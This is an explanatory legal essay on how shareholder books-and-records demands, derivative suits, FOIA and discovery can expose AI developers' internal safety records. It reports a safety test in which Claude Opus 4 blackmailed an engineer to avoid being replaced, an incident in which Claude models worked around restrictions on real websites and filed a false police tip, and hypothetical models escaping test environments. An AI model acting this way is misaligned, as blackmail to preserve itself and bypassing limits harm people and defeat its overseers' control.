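# Shareholder inspection rights and litigation discovery as channels of AI oversight

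## What AI companies keep internal and who can demand to see it

Under United States law, shareholder inspection rights and litigation discovery can each require a company to hand over internal documents. Inspection rights let shareholders read some of a company's records. Discovery lets each side of a lawsuit demand evidence from the other. Both are far older than the AI industry, and they apply to frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet.

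AI companies know a good deal about the risks of their systems that they have not published. Most of this internal safety information is in test results, incident logs, staff warnings, records of decisions to release models, and board papers.

### What stays inside

Developers test a model before releasing it and usually publish a summary. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a staged office scenario in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic published that percentage and a description of the set-up but kept the full set of transcripts. Readers also can't tell from a summary which tests a company ran but left out.

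An incident log records what has gone wrong at a company. The most serious entry would be a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, for example by leaving a test environment. Ordinary security breaches belong in the log too. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public.

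The same article reported that after the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The public learned of the memo only after he had left.

Records of launch decisions show who approved a release, on what evidence and over whose objections. At OpenAI, these decisions involve a Safety and Security Committee drawn from the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made the committee's powers a condition of not opposing OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Outsiders may not be able to tell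 from a model's release whether the committee had doubts about it.

Board papers are the slides, reports and minutes of directors' meetings. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe every board meeting of OpenAI's business arm. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety and security. An outsider would learn a lot from these papers, but a board knows only what managers tell it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, they said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman was back within a week. If the directors were right, their papers from that period were incomplete.

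Some company documents are available to anyone. The State of Delaware provided Anthropic's founding charter and its earlier versions for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its risks to investors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing run to more than 90 pages and include "existential risks to humanity." Because such disclosures cover what could go wrong, they are a poor substitute for a log of past incidents.

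### The legal terms

Shareholders own a corporation but do not run it. They usually elect a board of directors to oversee it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats OpenAI and Anthropic as deliberate departures from that model. Fan and Nguyen explain that large investors in a startup commonly take board seats, and that the board hires and fires senior managers and approves the budget. Evidence about a company's largest decisions therefore tends to be found at board level, and a shareholder's lawyer will usually start there.

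Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for their benefit rather than the directors' own. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith and without self-dealing (the duty of loyalty). Many directors think their fiduciary duty requires them to maximize the value of the shares. *Amoral Drift* builds on the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who think this belief is mistaken and is one reason companies drop their social commitments over time.

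A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's business arm is also one, but Jennings secured a stricter rule for it. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

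The public benefit corporation form gives directors discretion, but it does not give outsiders a right to company records. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the form as giving the board "legal latitude". Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an AI model therefore cannot demand records just because the company's charter mentions "humanity". OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a partial exception. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means everyone, but the public cannot instruct the attorney general.

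Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side can compel documents and testimony from the other and from third parties. If a family sues over advice that a chatbot gave their son, for example, their lawyers can ask for the company's tests of how the model handles talk of self-harm and can question the company's engineers under oath. In federal court, they may seek anything relevant to a claim or defense, as long as the burden is proportionate to what is at stake.

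The family may then hold documents that they cannot show to anyone, because judges in such cases routinely sign protective orders, which limit who may see documents exchanged in discovery and what the recipients may do with them. Other documents never reach the family because of privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice from a lawyer. Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. For example, an engineer's email asking the company's lawyer whether a failed test creates liability is privileged, but the company cannot use privilege to withhold the fact that the model failed.

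### Four routes to a document

A shareholder can begin with a books-and-records demand, which is a formal request to inspect corporate documents. In Delaware, Section 220 of the corporation law provides this right. The shareholder must state a proper purpose, meaning a reason reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. To investigate wrongdoing, they must also show a credible basis, which is modest evidence that wrongdoing may have occurred. A shareholder can also sue, and the most important type of suit for safety records is the derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Anyone, including people with no stake in the company, can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request records held by US federal agencies. People with a legal claim of their own can seek records through civil discovery.

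| Route | Who may use it | Cost to start | Documents it reaches | May the user publish them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books-and-records demand | A shareholder with a proper purpose | One share and a sworn letter; a court case if the company refuses | Mainly board minutes, board papers and other formal records | Usually not: companies set confidentiality terms first |
| Shareholder suit | For a derivative suit, someone who held shares when the alleged wrong took place | A court filing fee, plus lawyers, who often work for a share of any recovery | Little until a judge lets the case go ahead; after that, emails, test results and testimony relevant to the claim | The complaint, mostly yes; discovery material only as the protective order allows |
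| FOIA request | Anyone | Nothing to file; the agency may charge for searching and copying | Records a federal agency already holds, minus exempt material such as trade secrets | Yes |
| Civil discovery | A party to a lawsuit, typically someone claiming an injury | A court filing fee, plus lawyers, often on the same terms | Anything relevant and not privileged, from the other side or third parties | Only as the protective order allows, or once the material is in the open court file |

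Suppose a company has an internal report that a model tried to copy itself out of its test environment. A shareholder would probably get it if managers had presented it to the board, but probably not if it had stayed with the engineering team. In a lawsuit, the report's relevance to the claim would matter much more than where it was kept. A family suing over self-harm might never see it, because escape attempts have little to do with their case. A FOIA requester would have a chance only if the company had given a copy to a federal agency, and the company could then ask the agency to withhold it as confidential business information. However, only the FOIA requester could post the report online the same day they received it.

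Unlike private people, government lawyers can demand documents or testimony before they file any suit. They do this with an investigative subpoena, which state attorneys general use often.

### Whose law applies

For the two shareholder routes, a company's state of incorporation matters more than where it operates. American courts apply that state's law to disputes between shareholders and directors. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, but a shareholder who wants its board minutes invokes Delaware law because the company is incorporated there. FOIA and civil discovery hardly depend on the state of incorporation.

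| Company | State of incorporation | Corporate form | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most of the board | Listed on Nasdaq (ANT) |
| OpenAI | Delaware | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit | Private |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Ordinary business corporation | Listed on Nasdaq (GOOG, GOOGL) |
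| Meta | Delaware | Ordinary business corporation | Listed on Nasdaq (META) |
| Microsoft | Washington | Ordinary business corporation | Listed on Nasdaq (MSFT) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Texas | Ordinary business corporation | Listed on Nasdaq (SPCX) |

On the covers of their 2024 annual reports, Alphabet and Meta listed Delaware as their state of incorporation, and Microsoft listed Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025 that Meta was considering leaving Delaware, so a shareholder should check the latest annual report before sending an inspection demand. Meta is also new to this group, having called Muse Wonder its first frontier model in its third-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

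SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, and SpaceX (2026) presented AI to investors as one of its three business segments, beside space and connectivity. A shareholder interested in xAI's safety testing therefore has to approach a company whose board also oversees rockets and satellites. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September lists it as a Texas corporation, and the company has used Texas law to limit shareholder suits.

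Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reported in June that some shareholder advocates wanted both companies to remain in Delaware, where two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, because its law protects shareholders' access to the courts. Kyle Seeley, head of stewardship at New York State's public pension fund, argued that avoiding Texas would settle many concerns about the two offerings. Anthropic stayed in Delaware, but the state had weakened its protections for shareholders by narrowing their inspection rights in 2025.

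When a company lists on a stock exchange, members of the public can buy its shares. SpaceX went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic followed on November 19 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Those investors have almost no say in who runs the company. The trust chooses most of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. But in Delaware the right to inspect comes with owning stock, however few votes the stock carries, so a person with one Anthropic share can send the same inspection demand as a pension fund.

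OpenAI's shares are not sold on an exchange. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described its business arm as a largely investor-owned Delaware corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake at 26% when the restructuring closed and Microsoft's at roughly 27%, with current and former employees and other investors holding the remaining 47%. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes Altman ruling out a listing in 2026. For now, the people able to inspect OpenAI's books are mostly insiders and large funds, who have their own reasons to avoid a dispute with it. Others may have an indirect route through Microsoft, whose stock anyone can buy and whose directors presumably receive documents about an investment of that size. Such a demand would fall under Washington law and would reach only what Microsoft itself holds.

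### Oversight as a by-product

These routes were designed for purposes other than supervising AI. Inspection rights and shareholder suits let investors check on a company's managers. Injury suits compensate the injured, and discovery gets evidence before a judge or jury. Congress passed FOIA to open up the government's own files. These routes are de facto channels of oversight because they sometimes do a regulator's work, bringing out safety information as a by-product.

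Shareholder inspection rights and litigation discovery were designed to serve investors and litigants, which limits what they reveal. A pension fund can ask for board papers about a security breach because a breach can cost shareholders money. A biologist who buys one share only to read a model's bioweapons tests lacks a proper purpose, because the request has no connection to the investment. An injured person's lawyer asks for whatever helps prove the injury, and the client may then settle while the documents are still under a protective order. An injury suit also requires an injury, but much of the concern about frontier models is about harm that has not happened yet.

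Shareholder inspection and litigation discovery can produce material that employees wrote for one another without outside readers in mind. Statutes that require developers to publish safety reports provide information earlier and on a schedule, but companies write those reports knowing the public will read them. A memo to the board, like the one Aschenbrenner sent, can show what people inside the company believed at the time and whom they told.

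## Demanding a company's books and records as a shareholder

A books-and-records demand in Delaware starts with a letter to the company. If the company refuses, the shareholder can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate disputes. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed Section 220, the law that governs both steps, so shareholders can now expect to see less than older guides describe.

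### The letter

A person who demands a company's records as a shareholder must own stock on the day they send the demand. In *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), Keesling, a consultant, had sent a healthcare company four demands in 2025. The first two failed because he did not yet own any shares, and the third failed because it was not under oath, so only the fourth counted.

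The sender must also still own stock when they sue. Wright (2026), in *Siyuan Ma v. iShopShops, Inc*, recommended rejecting a suit because a merger had cancelled the plaintiff's shares twelve days before she filed. An investor in an AI startup could lose the right to inspect in the same way if a larger company bought the startup. Mitchell and Wright are magistrates of the Court of Chancery, who try cases and write reports that a judge reviews if either side objects.

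A lawyer who sends the letter for a client must enclose a power of attorney, and the client must supply proof of ownership, such as a brokerage statement. Companies do reject demands on these technicalities. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes a demand that a lawyer emailed to a company called FloSports on behalf of an unnamed "group of investors", with no oath, power of attorney or proof of ownership. The investors tried twice more, but the Delaware Supreme Court still sided with the company.

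The letter must state a proper purpose. According to a guide on Mondaq, the usual ones are valuing the shares, contacting other shareholders, checking whether directors are independent, and investigating possible mismanagement or wrongdoing. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) lists improper purposes such as curiosity, disagreement with a board decision, and harassing the company into buying back the shares.

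Shareholders often have more than one motive for demanding records. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, Inc* (Hume, 2025), the company argued that an investor who asked for records to value his shares really wanted to force a buyout. Hume, a magistrate, held that a secondary improper purpose does not defeat a demand, and that the company has to prove the shareholder's main purpose is improper. A shareholder who also campaigns on AI safety can therefore inspect records, but needs a genuine reason as an investor for asking.

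Since 2025, the letter has also had to describe the purpose and the documents with "reasonable particularity". Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, found no earlier ruling on what that phrase means in the new statute and required only that the company be able to understand why the shareholder is asking and what kind of documents to look for. A request for "board minutes discussing security incidents since January 2026" would easily meet that standard.

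Some startups try to prevent inspection demands in advance. Keesling's stock option agreement contained a clause waiving his inspection rights. Mitchell found the wording clear but refused to enforce it, because Keesling had signed a standard form without a lawyer and nobody had discussed the clause with him. She accepted that an experienced investor with a lawyer and real bargaining power could waive the right. Such waivers matter at private AI companies, where employees and former employees are among the few people who own shares.

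### Evidence of wrongdoing

A shareholder can demand records to value their shares without suspecting wrongdoing, but one who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it. Delaware's courts describe this as the lowest burden of proof in the state's law, though mere suspicion does not meet it.

The leading example is *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund*, in which pension funds wanted to investigate a drug distributor's handling of opioids. Hume recounts that they could cite a "flood of government investigations and lawsuits", reports by several state attorneys general, and an offer to settle the national litigation for about $10 billion. The Court of Chancery ordered the company to hand over board-level documents about the investigations (Fox Rothschild has a short account). In December 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order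 and added that shareholders need not show that the wrongdoing would support a lawsuit.

The 2025 amendments left this test in place, and the Delaware Supreme Court has since applied it generously. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues) describes a July 2025 ruling in favor of a trust that owned Amazon shares and wanted to investigate anticompetitive conduct. The court held that unresolved lawsuits and investigations can supply a credible basis if they have advanced beyond untested allegations.

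Shareholders can also use news reports as evidence. A Rhode Island pension fund relied on them to investigate whether Paramount's controlling shareholder had blocked a sale of the company to sell her own stake first. The trial judge held that articles in reputable publications will generally be reliable enough, even if their sources are anonymous. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 that shareholders may use sufficiently reliable hearsay. The court also allowed evidence that emerged after the demand, but only in exceptional circumstances. The judges split 3–2, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (2026). The ruling should help shareholders of AI companies, since employees with safety concerns often speak to reporters anonymously.

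A bad result does not justify an inspection without some sign of misconduct. The investor in Hume's case had put about $1.5 million into a company developing software for autistic children. For years the founder sent him hopeful texts about deals with hospitals and other large clients, while the shares barely rose. Hume found the texts optimistic rather than dishonest, and saw no credible basis for an investigation. A shareholder who can show only that an AI model misbehaved also needs some evidence that directors or officers knew of the danger and ignored it, or misled people about it.

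### The company's reply and the lawsuit

If the company refuses the demand or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can sue. Often the two sides first negotiate which documents the company will produce and who may see them. In the software case, they agreed on much of the list but not on the confidentiality agreement, and the investor sued.

The Court of Chancery aims to resolve inspection suits in 60 to 90 days, Wright notes, but four recent cases under the amended statute all took longer.

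| Case | Magistrate | Days from filing to report | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Moran v. Unation* | Wright | 181 | Nearly everything requested, after the company failed to defend itself |
| *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project* | Hume | 138 | Records for valuing the shares, none for investigating wrongdoing |
| *Siyuan Ma v. iShopShops* | Wright | 109 | Nothing, because the plaintiff no longer owned shares |
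| *Keesling v. World Class Health* | Mitchell | 193 | Some records, but fewer than requested |

A company can also make the process look expensive. World Class Health told Keesling that it expected a lawsuit to cost more than $300,000, and offered him $200,000 for his shares if both sides dropped their claims. He turned down the offer and represented himself at trial.

### Emails before 2025

Until 2025, Section 220 gave shareholders access to "books and records" without defining the term. Courts usually took it to mean the company's charter, bylaws, board minutes and related board papers. The main dispute was over whether it also covered emails.

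In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), an investor in the data-analysis company Palantir asked for emails as well as formal records. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed it to see the emails because Palantir had conducted corporate business by email instead of through formal resolutions and minutes. Blank Rome's *Delaware 'Books and Records' Law Is Keeping up with Tech* explains that a company that documents its decisions in the traditional way can still usually keep its emails out of an inspection.

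Shareholders could sometimes get emails from below board level too. In a 2022 case against the chipmaker Nvidia, the Supreme Court approved access to officers' emails because the shareholders had specifically alleged that the officers discussed the subject in them. But this remained unusual. In a December 2025 decision under the old law, involving the advertising company The Trade Desk, the court treated informal board materials as the exception (Morris James, 2026).

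Under *KT4*, a shareholder of an AI company that made its safety decisions in a chat channel would have had a good argument for inspecting the messages, but the request must now meet the requirements of a much stricter statute.

### The 2025 amendments

Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 on March 25, 2025. It applies to demands made after February 17 of that year. "Books and records" now means a closed list of nine kinds of document:

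- the certificate of incorporation
- the current bylaws
- minutes of shareholder meetings, and written consents by which shareholders acted without a meeting
- communications sent to shareholders generally
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of board and committee actions
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with its actions
- annual financial statements
- agreements that give particular shareholders certain powers over the company
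- questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence

A shareholder can get shareholder minutes, shareholder communications and financial statements only for the three years before the demand. The statute sets no such limit for board minutes and materials, which are the most useful records for someone investigating safety, but a court can still impose one. Wright limited Moran, a former chief executive of the events platform Unation, to three years of board papers because the alleged problems had begun in 2023.

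A shareholder can get documents outside the list in two situations. The first is when a company lacks minutes, shareholder consents, annual financial statements or, if it is listed, independence questionnaires. The court may then order it to produce their "functional equivalent". Wright takes this to mean documents that contain substantially the same information and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. He accepted tax returns, ownership tables and valuation records as a substitute for Unation's missing financial statements, but not for its minutes. If directors of an AI company approved a model's release by text message and nobody took minutes, the texts could qualify.

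The other exception covers any specific record, but the shareholder must show a compelling need for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is "necessary and essential" to their purpose. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable, whereas the ordinary civil standard requires only that it be more likely than not. The record must be central to the shareholder's purpose and unavailable elsewhere.

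The magistrates differ on how much the "compelling need" requirement adds. Hume thinks it requires more than the old law, under which a shareholder only had to demonstrate a need. Wright doubts that it adds anything to the requirement that the record be necessary and essential. He also rejected a reading of "specific records" that would have made shareholders identify each document by details such as its author and date. His rejection of that reading matters a great deal to outsiders, who rarely know which documents exist.

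Both magistrates granted some records under this exception, but their rulings are weak support for a safety-related demand that the company contests, because neither case involved a shareholder who overcame a company's opposition to get emails about wrongdoing. Unation never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright had to accept Moran's allegations as true. Hume granted tax returns, appraisals and records of assets and liabilities, but only so that the investor could value his shares.

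The amendments also confirm that a company may put reasonable limits on who sees the documents and how they use them. It may black out anything not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose and withhold most privileged documents. If the shareholder later sues over what they find, the company can require the complaint to incorporate everything the company produced. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, point out that this stops a shareholder from quoting selectively. For example, if a complaint quotes one slide warning the board about a model, the company could use the rest of the presentation to argue that the board had a plan, and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

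No court has struck down the new inspection rules. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld two other sections of Senate Bill 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway* (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). The court did not rule on the inspection section because the challengers had not contested it.

### Inspection in Texas

Texas law matters mainly for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025), a shareholder needs a proper purpose to inspect records and must either have held shares for at least six months or own at least 5% of the company. The first people to buy SpaceX shares on the exchange, in June 2026, will have held them for six months in December.

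The Texas statute excludes emails, text messages and similar electronic communications from the records shareholders can inspect, unless the message itself carries out an action by the corporation. Shareholders might be able to inspect an email in which directors approve a model's release, but they could not inspect one in which an engineer objects to it.

Texas law gives shareholders broader access to other documents. Its statute covers minutes, accounting records and "other records" that are reasonably related to the shareholder's purpose, whereas Delaware's has a closed list. Under that wording, a SpaceX shareholder could ask for a written report on an xAI safety test even if the report had never reached the board. A shareholder in a Delaware company would need to use the exception for compelling need to get such a report.

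A listed Texas company can refuse a demand that it reasonably determines is connected with a current or expected lawsuit between it and the shareholder, or with a derivative suit by that shareholder. In Delaware, gathering evidence for a possible derivative suit is one of the main reasons to inspect records, but a Texas shareholder who admits to that aim gives the company grounds to refuse. The shareholder can still ask a court to order the company to produce the records, and may be able to get documents through discovery if a lawsuit is already under way.

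### A demand with one Anthropic share

None of the inspection rulings described here concerned the safety of an AI model. Demands are private letters that usually become public only if the shareholder sues, so companies may have received undisclosed demands about AI safety. In a partial precedent, the Court of Chancery ordered Facebook, now Meta, in 2019 to open records about its handling of users' data after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users.

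Suppose someone bought one Anthropic share for $83 in the November 2026 offering (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They now want to know what the board knew about an incident report that Anthropic had published on October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

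The shareholder should write that they want to investigate whether directors and officers failed to oversee the risk that models would act outside their limits. Writing that they want to find out whether Claude is dangerous would sound like curiosity. The letter could ask for board and committee minutes from 2026 that discuss these incidents or internet access during evaluations, and for the materials directors received.

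Anthropic's report would be good evidence that the incidents happened, but weaker evidence of wrongdoing by anyone in charge, because publishing the report and cutting off internet access suggest that managers responded. The shareholder would do better to emphasize how long one incident took to detect and report. In July, one Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to October 2026 coverage in Fortune and The Business Times. A court might find that the delay gives a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, but the case would be much stronger with evidence that someone had warned senior managers earlier.

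If the shareholder passes that test, the closed list determines most of what they can get.

| Document | Reachable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board or committee minutes discussing the incidents | Yes | On the list |
| A board resolution restricting internet access | Yes, if the board passed one | On the list as a record of board action |
| A slide deck the board used in deciding what to do | Yes, with unrelated parts blacked out | On the list as board material |
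| A briefing the board received but did not act on | Uncertain | The list covers materials connected with board actions |
| Papers of the trust that elects most directors | Probably not | The trust is separate from the board |
| Engineers' chats about the incidents | Almost certainly not | Not on the list, and no substitute for minutes |
| Raw evaluation logs | Almost certainly not | Not on the list, and they show what the model did, not what directors knew |

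Minutes that never mention the incidents would be informative too, since they could support an oversight claim against the directors. To get the chats or logs, the shareholder would need clear and convincing evidence that they were essential to the investigation, which is hard to show without having seen them. A leaked message showing that managers had hidden test results from the board might be enough.

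The purchase date also weakens the demand, because the shareholder bought in November, after Anthropic had disclosed the incidents. A derivative suit generally requires someone who owned shares at the time of the wrong, so Anthropic could argue that the documents would be useless to this shareholder. In *Saito v. McKesson HBOC* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat the purchase date as an automatic cut-off for inspection. It recognized that shareholders can also use what they find to press the board for reforms or propose a resolution. But it warned that a shareholder's purpose may be doubtful if the wrongdoing happened well before the purchase, especially if the shareholder only wants to bring a derivative suit.

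The shareholder should therefore say that they want to raise the matter with the board and other investors, if that is true. Someone who held Anthropic stock throughout 2026, such as an employee or an early investor, would be in a stronger position, but would first need to check whether they had signed a waiver.

If the letter arrived on Monday, December 7, 2026, Anthropic would have until December 14 to reply. A suit filed the next day would lead to a magistrate's report between early May and late June 2027, if it took as long as the Trematerra and Keesling cases. Even then, the shareholder would probably receive the minutes under a confidentiality agreement that barred posting them online. The share would be more useful for investigating a later incident, because the shareholder would already own it when the incident happened.

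## Suing directors and the company as a shareholder

A shareholder who has inspected board minutes usually has to keep them confidential but can quote them in a lawsuit. The company can ask the court to black out parts of the complaint, but the rest of the complaint and the judge's rulings are public. Two such lawsuits revealed how little time the directors of an ice cream maker and an aircraft manufacturer had spent on safety before people died.

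Shareholders can bring two main kinds of suit. In a derivative suit, they sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. In a securities class action, investors sue over their own losses, arguing that the company misled them about something that affected the share price.

### How a derivative suit proceeds

Under section 327 of Delaware's corporation law, the shareholder must have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong, or have inherited it from someone who did. They must also keep the stock until the case ends.

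The shareholder must also get past the board, because directors normally decide whether a company sues. A shareholder can demand that the board sue, but judges rarely overturn a refusal, so most shareholders instead argue that a demand would be futile. In *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to consider the directors one by one. The shareholder can skip the demand if at least half of the directors gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who gained from it or faces such liability.

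The defendants then ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the shareholder's specific allegations are true, but usually allows no discovery before ruling. Shareholders therefore need strong evidence before they can get discovery, so Delaware's judges have long urged them to inspect the company's records first.

If the suit survives, discovery begins, but the board can still appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss the suit. Most of the remaining cases settle. Facebook shareholders who won access in 2019 to records about Cambridge Analytica took their case against Mark Zuckerberg and other directors to trial in July 2025. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified.

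### Proving a failure of oversight

Most company charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Delaware law doesn't allow that protection for bad faith, so shareholders who sue directors over a disaster usually have to prove bad faith. They do this with an oversight claim, often called a Caremark claim. The name comes from a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote in that case that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He also warned that such a claim might be the hardest in corporate law to win.

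In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders can prove the claim by showing either that directors made no effort to set up a monitoring system or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

The court gave shareholders more hope in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries makes ice cream and little else. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained the board's minutes through an inspection demand. He used them to argue that Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule that managers report on it. Managers had received positive listeria tests, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board. The board met in February 2015, six days after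 Texas officials notified the company of positive tests, and the minutes recorded no discussion of listeria.

Blue Bell argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show that the directors had tried to monitor safety themselves. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company with one product, and let the suit proceed. The parties settled for $60 million in 2020.

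The Boeing plaintiffs had far more evidence. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Pension funds from New York and Colorado used Section 220 to obtain about 44,000 documents, including directors' emails. The funds alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not regularly discuss it, and that employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the board. They also argued that directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem and left the response to managers.

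In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claims against Boeing's directors. Part of the evidence of bad faith was a statement by David Calhoun, the lead director, who told reporters that the board had considered grounding the aircraft after the first crash. On the facts alleged, this was false. Zurn inferred from this that the directors had known what they should have been doing. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

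The public got a redacted complaint and a ruling of about 100 pages that quoted the board's emails and minutes. Both documents reveal much more about the directors than about the software. Many of the engineers' own messages about the aircraft had already become public through Congress. Under the 2025 amendments, shareholders of an AI company would probably have to build such a case without directors' emails.

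### Applying the test to an AI developer's board

Directors of a frontier developer would argue that releasing a powerful model is a business risk, and that taking one is not bad faith. Delaware courts have accepted similar arguments. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), shareholders blamed directors for ignoring signs that the mortgage market was collapsing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims because he did not want judges to punish directors for failing to predict losses.

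A suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds is closer to AI. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, which thousands of customers installed. The board's cybersecurity committee had not reported to the full board in the two years before the attack came to light. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock still dismissed the suit in 2022, reasoning that a committee can do its job badly without acting in bad faith. He also doubted that directors could be liable for poor oversight of a business risk if the company had broken no law.

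That doubt matters a great deal for AI companies because few laws specifically govern how developers test AI models, whereas food and aviation were heavily regulated when Blue Bell and Boeing failed. However, California has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Directors who knowingly let a company violate that law could not defend their decision as an ordinary business risk. Shareholders could also argue that safety is as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. That argument would be easier to make against Anthropic, whose charter names responsible AI development as its public benefit.

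The outcome would depend on what the minutes and board papers showed.

| What the records show | Likely effect on an oversight claim |
| --- | --- |
| No discussion of model safety for two years | Strong support, as at Blue Bell |
| A safety committee that meets and reports regularly | Usually defeats a claim that the board had no monitoring system |
| A safety committee that rarely reports | Weak support by itself, as at SolarWinds |
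| A memo warning the board that models were escaping test environments, with no response | Strong support if directors understood the memo and chose to do nothing |
| A debate about a troubling test result, followed by a vote to release the model | Weak support, because directors considered the risk |
| Legal advice that a release would violate a safety law, followed by a vote to release | Very strong support, though the company would try to withhold the advice as privileged |

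OpenAI's directors could cite their Safety and Security Committee as evidence that they had a system for overseeing safety, so a shareholder would have a better case arguing that the board ignored warnings than that it had no such system. Shareholders can also sue officers, who have oversight duties within their own areas of responsibility, as the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's. A shareholder could therefore sue a head of safety who deliberately hid serious test results from the board.

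Shareholders bringing a derivative suit also have to identify harm to the company. If a model left its test environment and engineers shut it down within an hour, the company might have lost almost nothing. Shareholders would have a much stronger case after a fine, a costly shutdown or many injury suits, but by then the information the suit brought out would be less useful as a warning.

### *Rosen v. Pichai* and other suits over AI

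In 2026, shareholders filed derivative suits against the leaders of Alphabet and Apple over the data used to train AI, not the safety of the models. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes the claim that Apple's executives and directors knowingly used copyrighted material.

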